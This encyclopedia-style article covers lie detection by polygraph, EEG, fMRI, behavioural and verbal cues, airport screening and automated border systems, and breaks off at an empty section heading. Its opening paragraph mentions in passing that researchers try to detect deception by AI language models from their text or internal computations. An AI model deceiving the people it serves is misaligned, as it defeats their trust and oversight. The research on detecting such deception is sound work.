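# Lie detection by brain imaging and by behaviour in courts, security work and AI systems

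## What lie detectors measure and how their accuracy is stated

Lie detection is the attempt to tell whether a person is lying, either from what the person says and does or from measurements of the body or brain. The broader term credibility assessment covers any judgement of whether someone is telling the truth, whether by eye, by interview or by instrument. The best-known instrument is the polygraph, which records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the electrical conductance of the skin while a person answers questions. Two later methods are electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. Researchers now also try to detect when AI language models are being deceptive, using the text the models produce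 or the numbers they compute internally while producing it.

All of these methods raise the question of whether it is better to watch what someone does or to measure what happens inside them. One argument for measuring is that people are poor at detecting lies by watching. They recognise about 47% of lies and about 61% of truths, according to *Fast & furious* (2024), a study of lie detection by reaction time. *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (2026) attributes this to the cues, since honest people make the same faces and movements as liars. Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues (2014) explain in *fMRI Lie Detection* that the polygraph detects the emotion deception causes, whereas a brain scan measures changes tied to thinking and so might in principle detect the process of deception itself. Whether it does so in practice depends on what the tester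 is looking for.

### False statements, lies, deception and concealed knowledge

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, whether or not it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives two examples. Someone who sincerely warns that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction, when it has none, says something false but does not lie. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner under interrogation says that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing him to be with his cousins, but the guards find the comrade in the cemetery and arrest him. The prisoner lied, even though what he said was true. Even a perfect lie detector would therefore not flag an honest eyewitness who picked out the wrong man.

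Many philosophers add that a liar must intend the listener to believe the statement. Others object that a guilty witness who says "I did not do it" in the face of overwhelming evidence is lying, even if he expects nobody to believe him. The disagreement matters for lie detection because participants in most laboratory studies give false answers on the experimenter's instructions and have little reason to think they are fooling anyone. Under the stricter definition, many of those answers would not be lies.

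Deception is an attempt to cause a false belief in someone else, with or without a false statement. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true, but she went out with him the night before. An unmarried person can also deceive without words by wearing a wedding ring. In ordinary usage "deceive" implies success, but investigators care about attempts even when they fail.

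Concealed knowledge is information that a person has and withholds. A person can withhold it without saying anything, and some philosophers hold that leaving people ignorant is not deceiving them. Having the knowledge is not in itself a sign of guilt. A suspect may recognise the murder weapon because he used it, saw someone else use it, or read a description of it in a newspaper.

### From a signal to a lie

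Nobody has found a response that occurs only when people lie. The psychologist Gershon Ben-Shakhar regards this as the main obstacle to detecting deception directly (Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*). According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of American scientists, polygraph examiners claim only that certain bodily responses are stronger during deception than at other times. With every method, the lie has to be inferred from a measurement of something that is supposed to accompany it.

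The oldest form of lie detection infers guilt from fear. *Historical Techniques of Lie Detection* (Vicianova, 2015) describes a Chinese procedure from about 1000 BC in which the accused filled his mouth with dry rice and then spat it out. If the rice was still dry, he was judged guilty, on the theory that fear stops the flow of saliva. The usual theory of the polygraph is similar but has more steps. It holds that lying causes psychological arousal, arousal changes the body, sensors record the change, and an examiner or a computer converts the record into a score and then a verdict. The National Research Council pointed out that the verdict depends on every one of these steps, and it found several of them weak. Arousal produces different physical changes in different people, there is little evidence that lying means the same thing to everyone, and people become aroused for other reasons, including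 fear of a false accusation.

Another method infers lying from signs of mental effort. A liar generally has to keep two versions of events in mind and hold back the true one, which should slow the answer and increase activity in the brain regions that handle control and memory. The effect on speed is well established in the laboratory. Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2018), in *Memory-Based Deception Detection*, cite a meta-analysis of 114 studies with 3,307 participants that found large differences in reaction time between lying and telling the truth. But telling the truth can take effort too, and Farah and colleagues note that a well-rehearsed lie may be easier to tell than a painful truth.

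People also respond physically when they recognise a detail that means something to them: their skin conductance rises, their heart slows, their breathing becomes shallower and their pupils widen. EEG shows another response, the P300, which comes about 300 milliseconds or more after a rare and meaningful stimulus. These responses are evidence of memory, and showing that the person lied requires other facts about the case.

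The last set of signals comes from speech and requires no sensors on the body. Gamer and Ambach (2014), in *Deception research today*, describe a study in which Italian speakers talked more slowly and took longer to start when they misrepresented their opinions on social issues.

Gamer and Ambach also explain that the signals are so varied because deception combines several mental processes, including working memory, self-monitoring and the inhibition of a ready response. People use all of these when they are being honest too. A measure's discriminant validity is the degree to which it responds to lying itself rather than to things that accompany lying. Much of the dispute over lie detection is about discriminant validity.

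The National Research Council accepted that a test can be useful in certain settings without a strong theory behind it, but it wanted both accurate results and a strong theory. It compared the polygraph with airport X-ray machines. Engineers know how different materials appear in an X-ray image, so they have grounds to expect that the machine will reveal a weapon even if someone has hidden it in a new way. Without a theory of that kind, the only evidence for a lie detector's accuracy is its past results, which cover only the people and conditions that researchers have already tested.

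### Three test designs

A racing heart means nothing until there is something to compare it with. The three main designs differ in what the comparison is.

In an instructed-lie experiment, participants lie when the experimenter tells them to. One widely used version is the Sheffield lie test. *Does the inferior frontal sulcus play a functional role in deception?* (Verschuere, Schuhmann and Sack, 2012) used this test. Participants first reported which of 72 everyday actions, such as "Bought a newspaper", they had performed that day. Statements from the list then appeared on a screen, and the colour of the "yes" and "no" labels told participants whether to answer truthfully or lie. Each of 36 statements appeared once with each label colour, so the researchers could compare a truth and a lie from the same person about the same act. *Learning to Lie* (Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues,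 2012) used similar questions, such as "Did you drink water?" and "Did you greet a police officer?"

Comparing instructed lies with truthful answers shows, at best, what changes when people give false answers on command. It cannot show that the same change occurs in someone who has decided to lie and has something to lose. Geven and colleagues call self-initiated behaviour a key ingredient of real deception that studies of instructed lying lack.

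The comparison question test is a polygraph format used with real suspects and employees. In a robbery case, the examiner might ask, "Did you rob the bank on Friday?" An older format compares the reaction to that question with the reaction to a neutral one, such as "Is today Monday?" That comparison is unfair because an accusation of robbery would unsettle most people. The comparison question test replaces the neutral question with an uncomfortable one, such as "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" The examiner assumes that an innocent person will worry more about the petty theft and that the robber will worry more about the bank.

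At best, the chart can show that the accusation affected this person more than the comparison question did. Ben-Shakhar objects that honest suspects in a real investigation also find the accusation highly arousing, so they may react much as guilty ones do. The National Research Council reports that examiners often treat a stronger reaction to the accusation as a reason to ask more questions, and not necessarily as a sign of deception.

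In the concealed information test, the examiner looks for signs that a suspect recognises details of the crime, instead of asking whether he committed it. In a burglary case, the examiner asks where the burglar got in and offers the front entrance, the kitchen door, a bathroom window, the balcony and a room on the second floor. One of these is the critical item, the correct detail that only someone involved would recognise. If a suspect denies all knowledge of the burglary but reacts most strongly to the critical item in question after question, he probably knows more than he admits.

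This design lets the examiner set in advance the risk of wrongly implicating an innocent person, by choosing the number of questions and options, as long as the details of the crime have not leaked. If someone knows nothing of the crime, their strongest reaction should be equally likely to fall on any of the five options, so it lands on the critical item one time in five. The chance of this happening on four questions in a row is (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625. However, the test shows at best that the suspect recognises the details, and investigators still have to find out why. It also needs a specific event with secret details, so it cannot be used for routine security screening.

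### Measures of accuracy

To check a detector, researchers need ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who lied. Given that, each verdict belongs in one of four cells.

| | Person lied | Person told the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Test flags the person | a (lie caught) | b (false alarm) |
| Test clears the person | c (lie missed) | d (truth accepted) |

Sensitivity is the share of liars that the test flags, a / (a + c). Specificity is the share of truth-tellers that it clears, d / (b + d). Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and guessing gives 0.5. The unaided judges who recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths had a balanced accuracy of 0.54.

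The National Research Council showed that the more familiar "percent correct" is easy to inflate. In a workforce with very few spies, someone who declares every employee honest will almost always be right. Examiners can also call the hard cases inconclusive and leave them out of the count. In nine datasets from the US Department of Defense Polygraph Institute, the share of "no opinion" verdicts ranged from zero to 50%.

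Most tests yield a score, so sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold chosen for counting someone as a liar. The National Research Council worked through a hypothetical test of fixed quality. With a middling threshold, it correctly identifies 72.5% of liars and 72.5% of truth-tellers. A lower threshold catches 88% of liars but also flags half of the truth-tellers, while a higher one flags only 12% of truth-tellers but misses half of the liars. Where to set the threshold is a policy decision, and examiners do not always set it in the same place. In a 1981 study, six experienced interpreters rated the same 30 polygraph charts on an eight-step scale of confidence in guilt. Had all six used the same step as the threshold, their false alarm rates would have ranged from 27% to 76%.

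The AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of liars caught against the share of truth-tellers wrongly flagged at each threshold. The AUC equals the chance that the detector scores a random lie above a random truth, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The hypothetical test above has an AUC of 0.8. The AUC is good for comparing detectors, but it does not measure how a detector will perform at the threshold that a police force or an employer picks.

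None of these measures answers the question that a judge or an employer is likely to ask, which is how probable it is that a flagged person lied. That depends also on the base rate, the share of liars among the people tested. Write p for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Liars whom the test flags make up Se × p of everyone tested, and truth-tellers whom it flags make up (1 − Sp) × (1 − p). So:

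**P(lied | flagged) = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))**

When liars are rare, even a good test can produce far more false alarms than correct flags, which is the central difficulty in screening whole workforces. The same formula is easier to use with odds, because a flag multiplies the odds that the person lied by Se / (1 − Sp). For the unaided judges this factor is 0.47 / 0.39, or about 1.2, so their verdict of "liar" should hardly change anyone's estimate of those odds.

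### Three things that "accuracy" can mean

Claims that a method "can detect lies" often rest on a difference between group averages. Bratu, Zamfirache and colleagues (2026), in *Psychobiological Correlates of Instructed Deceptive Responding*, had 48 people answer ten neutral questions, on topics such as their names and daily activities, once truthfully and once falsely. On average, theta waves, a type of slow brain wave, were stronger at the front of the head during the false answers. This average difference may be of no help in telling whether a particular person is lying. *Deceptively simple*, a paper on individual differences in deception, describes the same problem with behavioural cues. A meta-analysis of 158 cues found that several, including vocal pitch, differ between liars and truth-tellers, but people vary so much, even when they are honest, that the cues are almost useless for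 catching a lie.

Accuracy can also mean how well a method tells a person's lies from the same person's truths. In an fMRI design that Farah and colleagues describe, each participant "steals" either a ring or a watch and then, in the scanner, denies taking each one. The analysis compares the false denial with the true one. Every participant lies about one of the items, so a high score does not show that the method would clear an innocent person.

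Courts and employers need a test that tells liars from truth-tellers, and here the results can look quite different. The psychiatrist Andrew Kozel and colleagues gave a second mock crime test to only the 25 of 36 participants whom their fMRI method had already classified correctly in a first. This time some committed the crime and some did not, and all of them denied it. The method flagged every guilty participant, but also 67% of the innocent ones. With a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 33%, a flag multiplies the odds of guilt by only about 1.5.

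## Judging credibility from speech and behaviour

Watching and listening need no equipment, and they work on a witness in court, a traveller at a desk or a recording made years ago. An interviewer can also examine one statement at a time. If a man says he spent Tuesday evening at his sister's house, the interviewer can ask what they ate and then ask the sister the same thing. A polygraph chart or a brain scan doesn't provide details to check in this way. A colleague or an opposing lawyer can later read the transcript and disagree with the interviewer's conclusion.

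Most of these advantages belong to judgements of what people say. The evidence for judging how they look while saying it is much weaker.

### Unaided judgement

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), the standard review of unaided judgement, combines 206 published and unpublished studies in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 statements by 4,435 speakers. Most judges rated many statements, so 24,483 is the number of judges and not, as some later papers describe it, the number of judgements. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 strangers, half of them lying, who each spoke for just under a minute.

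The judges were right about 54% of the time. The best group in any study averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but the extreme results came from studies with few judgements. After allowing for chance, Bond and DePaulo estimated that true accuracy varied between studies with a standard deviation of only 4.5 percentage points. They concluded that the occasional report of 70% accuracy is probably due to luck.

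People's slight ability to detect lies seems to depend on hearing the speaker. People who watched video without sound were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for sound alone and 54% for both together. In experiments that directly compared written transcripts with silent video, people did better with the transcripts.

Speakers with a strong motive to be believed looked less honest, whether or not they were lying. Judges watching silent video rated 54% of unmotivated speakers as truthful but only 47% of motivated ones. Bond and DePaulo argue that people picture a liar as tormented and anxious, and that an honest person who is afraid of being disbelieved can look the same way. Polygraph tests can also mistake an innocent suspect's fear for a sign of lying.

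Professional experience made no clear difference to accuracy. The review included 2,842 police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and others whose work exposes them to lies. In the 20 comparisons where experts and non-experts judged the same statements, the experts were no more accurate. Across the wider literature, experts were somewhat more suspicious than non-experts and averaged less than 55% accuracy.

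### Why training and experience help so little

People might fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because there are few signs to find. They do look for some wrong ones. Levine (2018), a communication researcher and a leading critic of lie detection from behavioural cues, notes that people across cultures and religions believe that liars avoid eye contact. But *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003), the meta-analysis of 158 cues mentioned earlier, found practically no difference in eye contact between liars and truth-tellers.

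They found little difference in other cues either. Researchers usually express such differences as *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The median *d* was about 0.1 for the cues with enough studies. If a cue follows a bell curve in both groups, a *d* of 0.1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested whether people detect lies poorly because they rely on the wrong cues or because the cues are weak. It compared the cues that influence people's judgements with those that actually accompany lies. People's intuitive judgements followed the valid cues better than their stated beliefs did, and the main limit was the weakness of the cues themselves. This evidence suggests that teaching people what to look for has limited value, and that finding ways to make liars and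 truth-tellers behave differently would be more useful.

Even the weak cues to deception may be weaker than they seem. *Lessons From Pinocchio* (Luke, 2019) simulated what happens when studies are small and journals prefer positive results. It concluded that many published effects may be greatly inflated, and that it is impossible to tell from the literature which are real.

In 2012 Leanne ten Brinke and a colleague studied televised appeals for missing relatives, some made by people who had murdered the relative. Raised eyebrows, smiles, fewer words and tentative phrases such as "I guess" together distinguished truthful from deceptive appeals with 90% accuracy, according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*. A replication by ten Brinke, Sprigings and colleagues (2025), *Behavioral detection of emotional, high-stakes deception*, applied the same cues to new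 cases. Some of the individual differences reappeared, but the combined cues did no better than chance. Low stakes cannot explain the failure, because these were lies about murder told on national television.

Training improves lie detection modestly. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, combined 30 studies and found an average improvement of 0.33 standard deviations. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, trained people caught more lies but were hardly any better at recognising truths. Training that focused on what people say helped more than training that focused on body language.

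Experience also teaches lie-catchers less than it might because, as the psychologist Paul Ekman pointed out, they get too little feedback. A customs officer who lets a smuggler through will usually never find out. *Deceptively simple*, by Wright and colleagues, cites another meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, which suggests that whether a lie is caught depends more on the liar's skill than on the judge's.

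### Making liars work harder

If the natural differences between liars and truth-tellers are small, an interviewer can try to enlarge them. One proposal relies on the theory that lying takes mental effort. The interviewer gives everyone an extra task, such as telling the story backwards, and liars should struggle more because they have less attention to spare. The psychologist Aldert Vrij and colleagues reported in 2012 that this worked.

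Brimbal, Jones and Quinby (2025), in *Does telling a story in reverse elicit cues to deceit?*, repeated the two experiments with a plan registered in advance. Participants carried out a mission, then lied about it in one interview and told the truth in another, giving each account in both forward and reverse order. The truthful accounts were more detailed and more plausible, but telling the story backwards did not widen these differences or make people who read or watched the interviews more accurate overall at telling lies from truth.

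Vrij and Leal (2023) replied that they agreed about the technique, though they complained that the replication's participants were less motivated and that its online judges may not have been paying attention. They said that methods of this kind had been only 58% accurate for truths and 63% for lies in an earlier meta-analysis, and that they no longer recommended them. They also advised against two other ways of adding cognitive load, making suspects hold eye contact and making them remember a car's number plate.

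The best result cited comes from interviewing two suspects together and making them take turns telling the story. Truthful pairs continued each other's accounts more smoothly, while lying pairs repeated each other more and took longer to start. Observers who knew to look for these signs distinguished liars from truth-tellers correctly 77% of the time. The method requires two suspects with a shared story.

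Vrij's group now puts more weight on how truth-tellers and liars differ in strategy. Truth-tellers are generally willing to tell everything, but they leave things out because they do not know how much detail the interviewer wants or cannot remember everything at once. Liars prefer a simple story, which is easier to repeat consistently and less likely to contain something incriminating. An interviewer who encourages people to say more should therefore get more new information from truth-tellers than from liars. Telling the story backwards has returned, this time as an aid to memory.

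Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017), in *A cognitive approach to lie detection*, pooled studies of interviews that added mental load, encouraged people to say more or used unexpected questions. Total accuracy was 71%, against 56% for ordinary interviews. That is a large improvement if it is real, but many of the studies collected few verdicts. In about 40% of them, each judge interviewed one person and gave one verdict. With that design, 50 judges produce only 50 verdicts, whereas 50 judges who each rate 20 recordings produce 1,000. The margin of error with 50 verdicts is about 14 percentage points either way, so a few studies with high accuracy by chance can raise an average considerably.

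### Holding back the evidence

A different method starts from what the investigator already knows. Suppose someone has stolen a wallet from a briefcase, and police have found a suspect's fingerprints on the briefcase. An interviewer who begins by mentioning the fingerprints gives a guilty suspect the chance to invent an innocent explanation for them.

The strategic use of evidence is an interviewing technique that Pär Anders Granhag and Maria Hartwig developed in Sweden. The interviewer withholds the evidence, such as fingerprints on a briefcase, and asks the suspect for a full account. She then asks questions that cover the possible innocent explanations, such as whether the suspect saw or touched the briefcase. An innocent person who moved it has little reason to hide this, while a guilty one tends to avoid the subject or deny it. The interviewer reveals the evidence only after these questions,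 and then asks about any contradiction.

Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, tested the technique with 82 Swedish police trainees, who each interviewed one mock suspect. Those who had learned it judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the others. Luke, Hartwig and colleagues (2016) later tested it with 59 experienced American officers and found lower accuracy but a similar gap, with 65% correct among those trained in the technique and 43% among the rest.

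These results are better than any in the literature on demeanour, most likely because the interviewer is comparing a statement with a fact. The technique therefore requires accurate evidence that the suspect does not know about. An innocent person can also contradict that evidence, because they have forgotten something or are afraid to admit they were near the scene.

### Counting details that can be checked

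When there is no such evidence, an investigator may find leads to some in the statement itself. Galit Nahari and colleagues proposed the verifiability approach, which assumes that liars want to give details to sound convincing but do not want to give any that an investigator can check. Truth-tellers should therefore mention more named companions, card payments, phone calls and places with cameras than liars do.

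The meta-analysis *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) supports the prediction. Across 28 comparisons, truth-tellers gave more checkable details, with a *d* of 0.49. Under the same bell-curve assumption, this gives an AUC of about 0.64, and a cut-off halfway between the two averages would classify about 60% of each group correctly. The effect was larger when the statement was a suspect's alibi, but smaller when participants had an incentive to appear credible, which is worrying for a method meant for police suspects. The paper called for larger samples and replications by independent teams.

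A score of this quality is not enough to decide a case, but the details are still useful because someone can check them.

Two older systems score the content of a statement more broadly. Criteria-based content analysis looks for features such as unusual details and spontaneous corrections, which its developers expected in accounts of real experience. Reality monitoring looks for signs of memory, such as details of what the person saw and heard. A meta-analysis by Oberlader and colleagues, covering 3,429 participants or statements, found that both separated true from invented accounts by roughly one standard deviation, with no significant difference between them. But results varied enormously between studies, and there was no standard rule for deciding from a score whether a statement was true.

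The total number of details in a statement, checkable or not, is the best of the commonly studied verbal cues to lying, with a *d* of 0.55, according to Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021) in *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity*. But practitioners told them that this cue was of little use, partly because nobody can count details during a live interview.

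Bruno Verschuere and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether a statement was truthful solely by how detailed it seemed. In *The Use-the-Best Heuristic Facilitates Deception Detection*, they reported accuracy between 59% and 79%. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025) reanalysed two of the studies in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* and confirmed the improvement in one but not the other.

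### How lies usually come to light

Levine thinks researchers have been wrong to focus on cues to lying. In an essay on his website, he calls cue research "a poster child" for the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings in social science do not hold up when others repeat the work. He accepts that liars give fewer details on average, but thinks this is little help in judging a particular person. There is no set number of details that an honest account of an evening should contain.

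His alternative, truth-default theory, holds that people normally believe what they hear without considering whether it is true. Because most statements are honest, they are usually right to do so. People become suspicious when they notice a motive to lie, an inconsistency or a warning from someone else, and they settle the matter with evidence or a confession.

Laboratory studies remove nearly all the outside information that people use to discover lies in everyday life. Bond and DePaulo acknowledge that their judges had to decide on the spot, with no chance to investigate and no knowledge of who had a reason to lie. They cite a 2002 survey by Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues that asked people how they had discovered a lie. Few had relied on the liar's behaviour at the time. Most described physical evidence or information from third parties, and the discovery often took days, weeks or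 months.

Laboratory studies also use equal numbers of true and false statements. Because people tend to believe others, they are right more often when most speakers are honest. Bond and DePaulo estimated that accuracy would be about 60% where almost nobody lied and about 48% where almost everyone did. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses their data, taking this effect into account.

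Active questioning can detect lies far more accurately than passive observation. Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014) gave participants a chance to cheat in a trivia game for money, then had five experienced US federal agents interview 89 of them about it. The agents were correct in 98% of cases. They could ask whatever they liked, and many of the cheaters confessed. The agents could also come to know the experiment's single situation well, so the 98% figure does not carry over to open-ended investigations. Still, the experiment shows that interviewers can exceed the 54% accuracy of passive observers judging short statements.

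Levine and Vrij disagree about whether verbal cues are reliable enough to teach, but both would have an investigator ask for information and give little weight to fidgeting. Vrij told BBC Science Focus, in *How to actually catch a liar*, that the most common misconception about deception is "the idea that non-verbal lie detection works."

### Behaviour detection at US airports

From 2007, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) stationed behaviour detection officers at airports to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear and deception. Officers added up points for the signs they saw, and passengers with high enough scores faced extra questioning and searches.

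The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the scheme in *TSA Should Limit Future Funding for Behavior Detection Activities* (2013). The TSA had spent about $900 million on it by then. The auditors looked at four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies and found that people detect deception from behaviour at a rate equal to or slightly better than chance. Of 25 officers they interviewed, 21 said that some of the signs were subjective, and officers referred passengers at very different rates from one airport to another. The auditors also judged that an earlier government study, which had appeared to validate the method, used unreliable data. They recommended that the TSA limit the programme's funding until it had evidence that the signs worked.

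The TSA shortened its list to 36 signs and cited 178 sources in support. In a second review in 2017, the Government Accountability Office found that 175 of the 178 provided no valid evidence for the signs they were cited for. Many were news articles and opinion pieces. The review found no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 signs. The TSA did have access to better research, since Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis is among the TSA documents that the American Civil Liberties Union has published.

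An airport is close to the worst setting for judging credibility. Officers see strangers briefly and at a distance, often without hearing them speak, and many honest passengers are anxious, late or afraid of flying. Terrorists are also so rare that even a far better test would flag mostly innocent people.

### Machines that judge human lies

Automation could in principle remove the inconsistency between officers' judgements. Software might also find combinations of small signals that people miss, but it cannot detect deception from speech and behaviour that contain no sign of it.

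The best-known attempt in Europe was iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 with about €4.5 million from the European Union. Travellers answered an animated border guard's questions through a webcam while software analysed their small facial movements. An early test with 32 participants found an accuracy of about 75%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points because the sample was so small. When a journalist for The Intercept tried the system at the Serbian–Hungarian border in 2019, she answered all 16 questions truthfully, but it classified four of her answers as lies.

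AVATAR, a kiosk developed at the University of Arizona, also uses an animated interviewer and combines signals from the eyes, voice and body. US and European border agencies have taken part in trials. In 2018 Aaron Elkins, one of its developers, put its accuracy at 60 to 75%, and sometimes as high as 80%. Even if it were 75% accurate for both liars and truth-tellers, it would wrongly flag 2,500 of every 10,000 honest travellers.

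Programs that analyse only words can score well on the kind of data they were trained on. Loconte and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal Lie Detection Using Large Language Models*, trained a language model on true and false statements about opinions, past experiences and future plans. The model classified new statements of the same kinds with about 80% accuracy. When they trained it on only two kinds and tested it on the third, accuracy fell to about chance. The model had apparently learned only how people lie about particular subjects.

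*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), by Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, questions whether deception can be detected from text at all. It uses arguments that people wrote for claims they did or did not believe, and counts a text as deceptive only if it contradicts the writer's belief. The usual linguistic cues had almost no relation to deception in these texts. Several kinds of model, including large language models, performed well on older datasets but close to chance on this one. The older datasets may therefore contain other differences between true and false texts, such as topic, that a model can use without detecting deception.

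General-purpose chatbots have no special training in lie detection, and they can be too suspicious, whereas people tend to be too trusting. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, had AI judges assess recordings and transcripts of people who were lying or telling the truth. In one set of interrogations, the AI recognised 86% of lies but only 20% of truths, because it judged most speakers to be lying. Its balanced accuracy was 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A police force that tested such a tool only on confirmed liars would therefore greatly overestimate its accuracy. When the AI judged statements in which people described their friends and acquaintances, it leaned towards belief, as humans do.

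The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, allows police, border and asylum authorities to use AI systems "as polygraphs or similar tools" if other laws permit it, but classes these systems as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and state how accurate the system is. The Act also bans AI that infers emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban would cover an employer's lie detector that inferred fear from a job applicant's face, but not a program that analysed only the applicant's written answers.

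The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. A provider could formally comply by citing results from its own laboratory, so the rule's effect depends largely on whether regulators ask for tests on people and lies that were not used to develop the system.

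## The polygraph and the screening of employees

In the United States, police use the polygraph on suspects, and most departments also use it on job applicants. Security agencies use it on employees whom nobody suspects of anything. The National Research Council found in 2003 that many people in law enforcement and intelligence valued it above any other method when they had no direct evidence. The evidence that it works is much better for suspects than for employees.

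### One test from questions to verdict

Suppose $800 has disappeared from a shop's cash box, and Daniel, who works there, agrees to take a comparison question test. The examiner begins with an interview, which can last from half an hour to more than two hours. She goes through every question in advance to make sure he understands it, and she tries to convince him that the machine works. She may ask him to pick a playing card and deny having picked it, and then show him on the chart how she could tell he was lying. Examiners sometimes use trickery in these demonstrations.

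Then she attaches the sensors. Tubes around Daniel's chest and abdomen record his breathing, metal plates on two fingers record the electrical conductance of his skin, a cuff records changes in blood pressure, and a light sensor on a fingertip records his pulse. She asks three questions about the theft, each next to a comparison question such as "Have you ever stolen anything?" In the usual version of the test, she has already led Daniel to answer "no" to the comparison questions, although most people who do so are lying. In a newer version, the directed-lie test, she would tell him to answer them falsely. She goes through the whole list three times, recording one chart each time.

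*The Utah Numerical Scoring System* (Bell, Raskin and colleagues, 1999) explains one way to score the charts. For each sensor, the scorer compares Daniel's reaction to a question about the theft with his reaction to the comparison question next to it, and gives a score from −3 to +3. A minus score means that he reacted more to the theft question, a plus score that he reacted more to the comparison question, and zero that there was no noticeable difference. For skin conductance, a reaction twice as large as the other earns one point, three times as large two points, and four times as large three points, if the baseline is steady and the reaction is the largest on the chart. For blood pressure, a rise one and a half times as large earns a point. For breathing, the scorer looks mainly for shallower breaths, and for the finger pulse, a longer or deeper drop in its strength.

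Daniel's first chart might produce these scores:

| Question about the theft | Breathing | Skin conductance | Blood pressure | Finger pulse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did you take the money from the cash box? | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Did you take that $800? | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| On Friday, did you take the missing money? | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The −2 comes from a skin conductance reaction that measured 12 millimetres on the chart, against 4 millimetres for the comparison question. The whole chart totals −4. If the other two charts total −3 and −1, Daniel's final score is −8. A score of −6 or lower counts as deceptive, +6 or higher as truthful, and anything in between as inconclusive, so Daniel fails. If his third chart had totalled +2, his score would have been −5 and the result inconclusive.

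Many reactions are scored zero, so a few can decide the verdict. Bell and colleagues examined the scores of 50 people from an earlier experiment and found that about half of the skin conductance and blood pressure scores were zero, as were more than 70% of the breathing and finger pulse scores. Scorers do apply the rules consistently. In laboratory studies, two scorers who both reached a definite verdict agreed more than 95% of the time. But scorers can agree on how strongly Daniel reacted without knowing why he reacted.

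### Why an innocent person might fail

The test assumes that Daniel, if innocent, would worry more about the comparison questions than about those on the theft. But he could lose his job over the theft, so Ben-Shakhar's objection about honest suspects applies to him. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may show the reactions expected of liars if others believe they are guilty or if they belong to a stigmatised group.

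The examiner's manner may also affect the result. Some people's blood pressure rises simply because a doctor is measuring it, and a hostile examiner could have a similar effect. The comparison questions should cancel out general nervousness, which lasts throughout the test, but not fear that only the accusation provokes.

Polygraph examiners argue that the test should work better on real suspects than on laboratory volunteers. If worrying about being caught in a lie strengthens people's reactions, higher stakes should increase a thief's reaction to questions about the theft and an innocent person's reaction to the comparison questions. The National Research Council considered this plausible, but thought higher stakes might also make innocent people more afraid of a false accusation. Only one of the laboratory studies it reviewed gave participants something serious to lose outside the laboratory,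 and that study was too small to settle the question.

### The defenders and their critics

David Raskin and Charles Honts, two of the psychologists behind the Utah scoring system, are among the polygraph's leading scientific defenders. With Bell and John Kircher, they made their case in the journal of the American Polygraph Association, the examiners' professional body. In six laboratory experiments, most of them mock thefts, the Utah system correctly classified about 90% of both guilty and innocent participants. In two studies of real cases, scorers working from the charts correctly classified every innocent suspect and at least 92% of the guilty ones.

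The laboratory figures leave out inconclusive tests. If those count as failures, the system caught about 80% of the guilty participants and cleared about 83% of the innocent ones. This is still far better than people do by watching and listening.

Raskin and Honts, who defend some uses of the polygraph, reject the older format that compares accusations with neutral questions, which the National Research Council found still in use at the US National Security Agency. They want examiners to behave like psychologists conducting an interview, not like interrogators. Bell and colleagues state that nobody has validated their scoring system for hiring or for the periodic testing of employees with access to secrets, so their evidence gives no reason to think that it works in screening.

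The psychologist David Lykken, a prominent critic of the polygraph, doubted that examiners' experience showed much about their accuracy. Police usually turn to the polygraph when other evidence is weak, so there is often nothing that could expose a mistake. According to a 2005 article from the Center for Inquiry, an American sceptics' organisation, Lykken cited an examiner who told Minnesota's legislature in 1975 that he had given more than 20,000 tests and had never been shown to be wrong.

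Ben-Shakhar, citing Lykken and his fellow critic William Iacono, says that most researchers think the comparison question test lacks a scientific foundation. He and Lykken prefer the concealed information test, which does not depend on innocent people staying calm when accused.

The critics can accept the results that Bell and colleagues report from the Utah experiments. But they doubt whether a volunteer who "steals" something for an experimenter differs from one who does not in the same way that a thief differs from a frightened innocent employee.

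### The National Research Council's review

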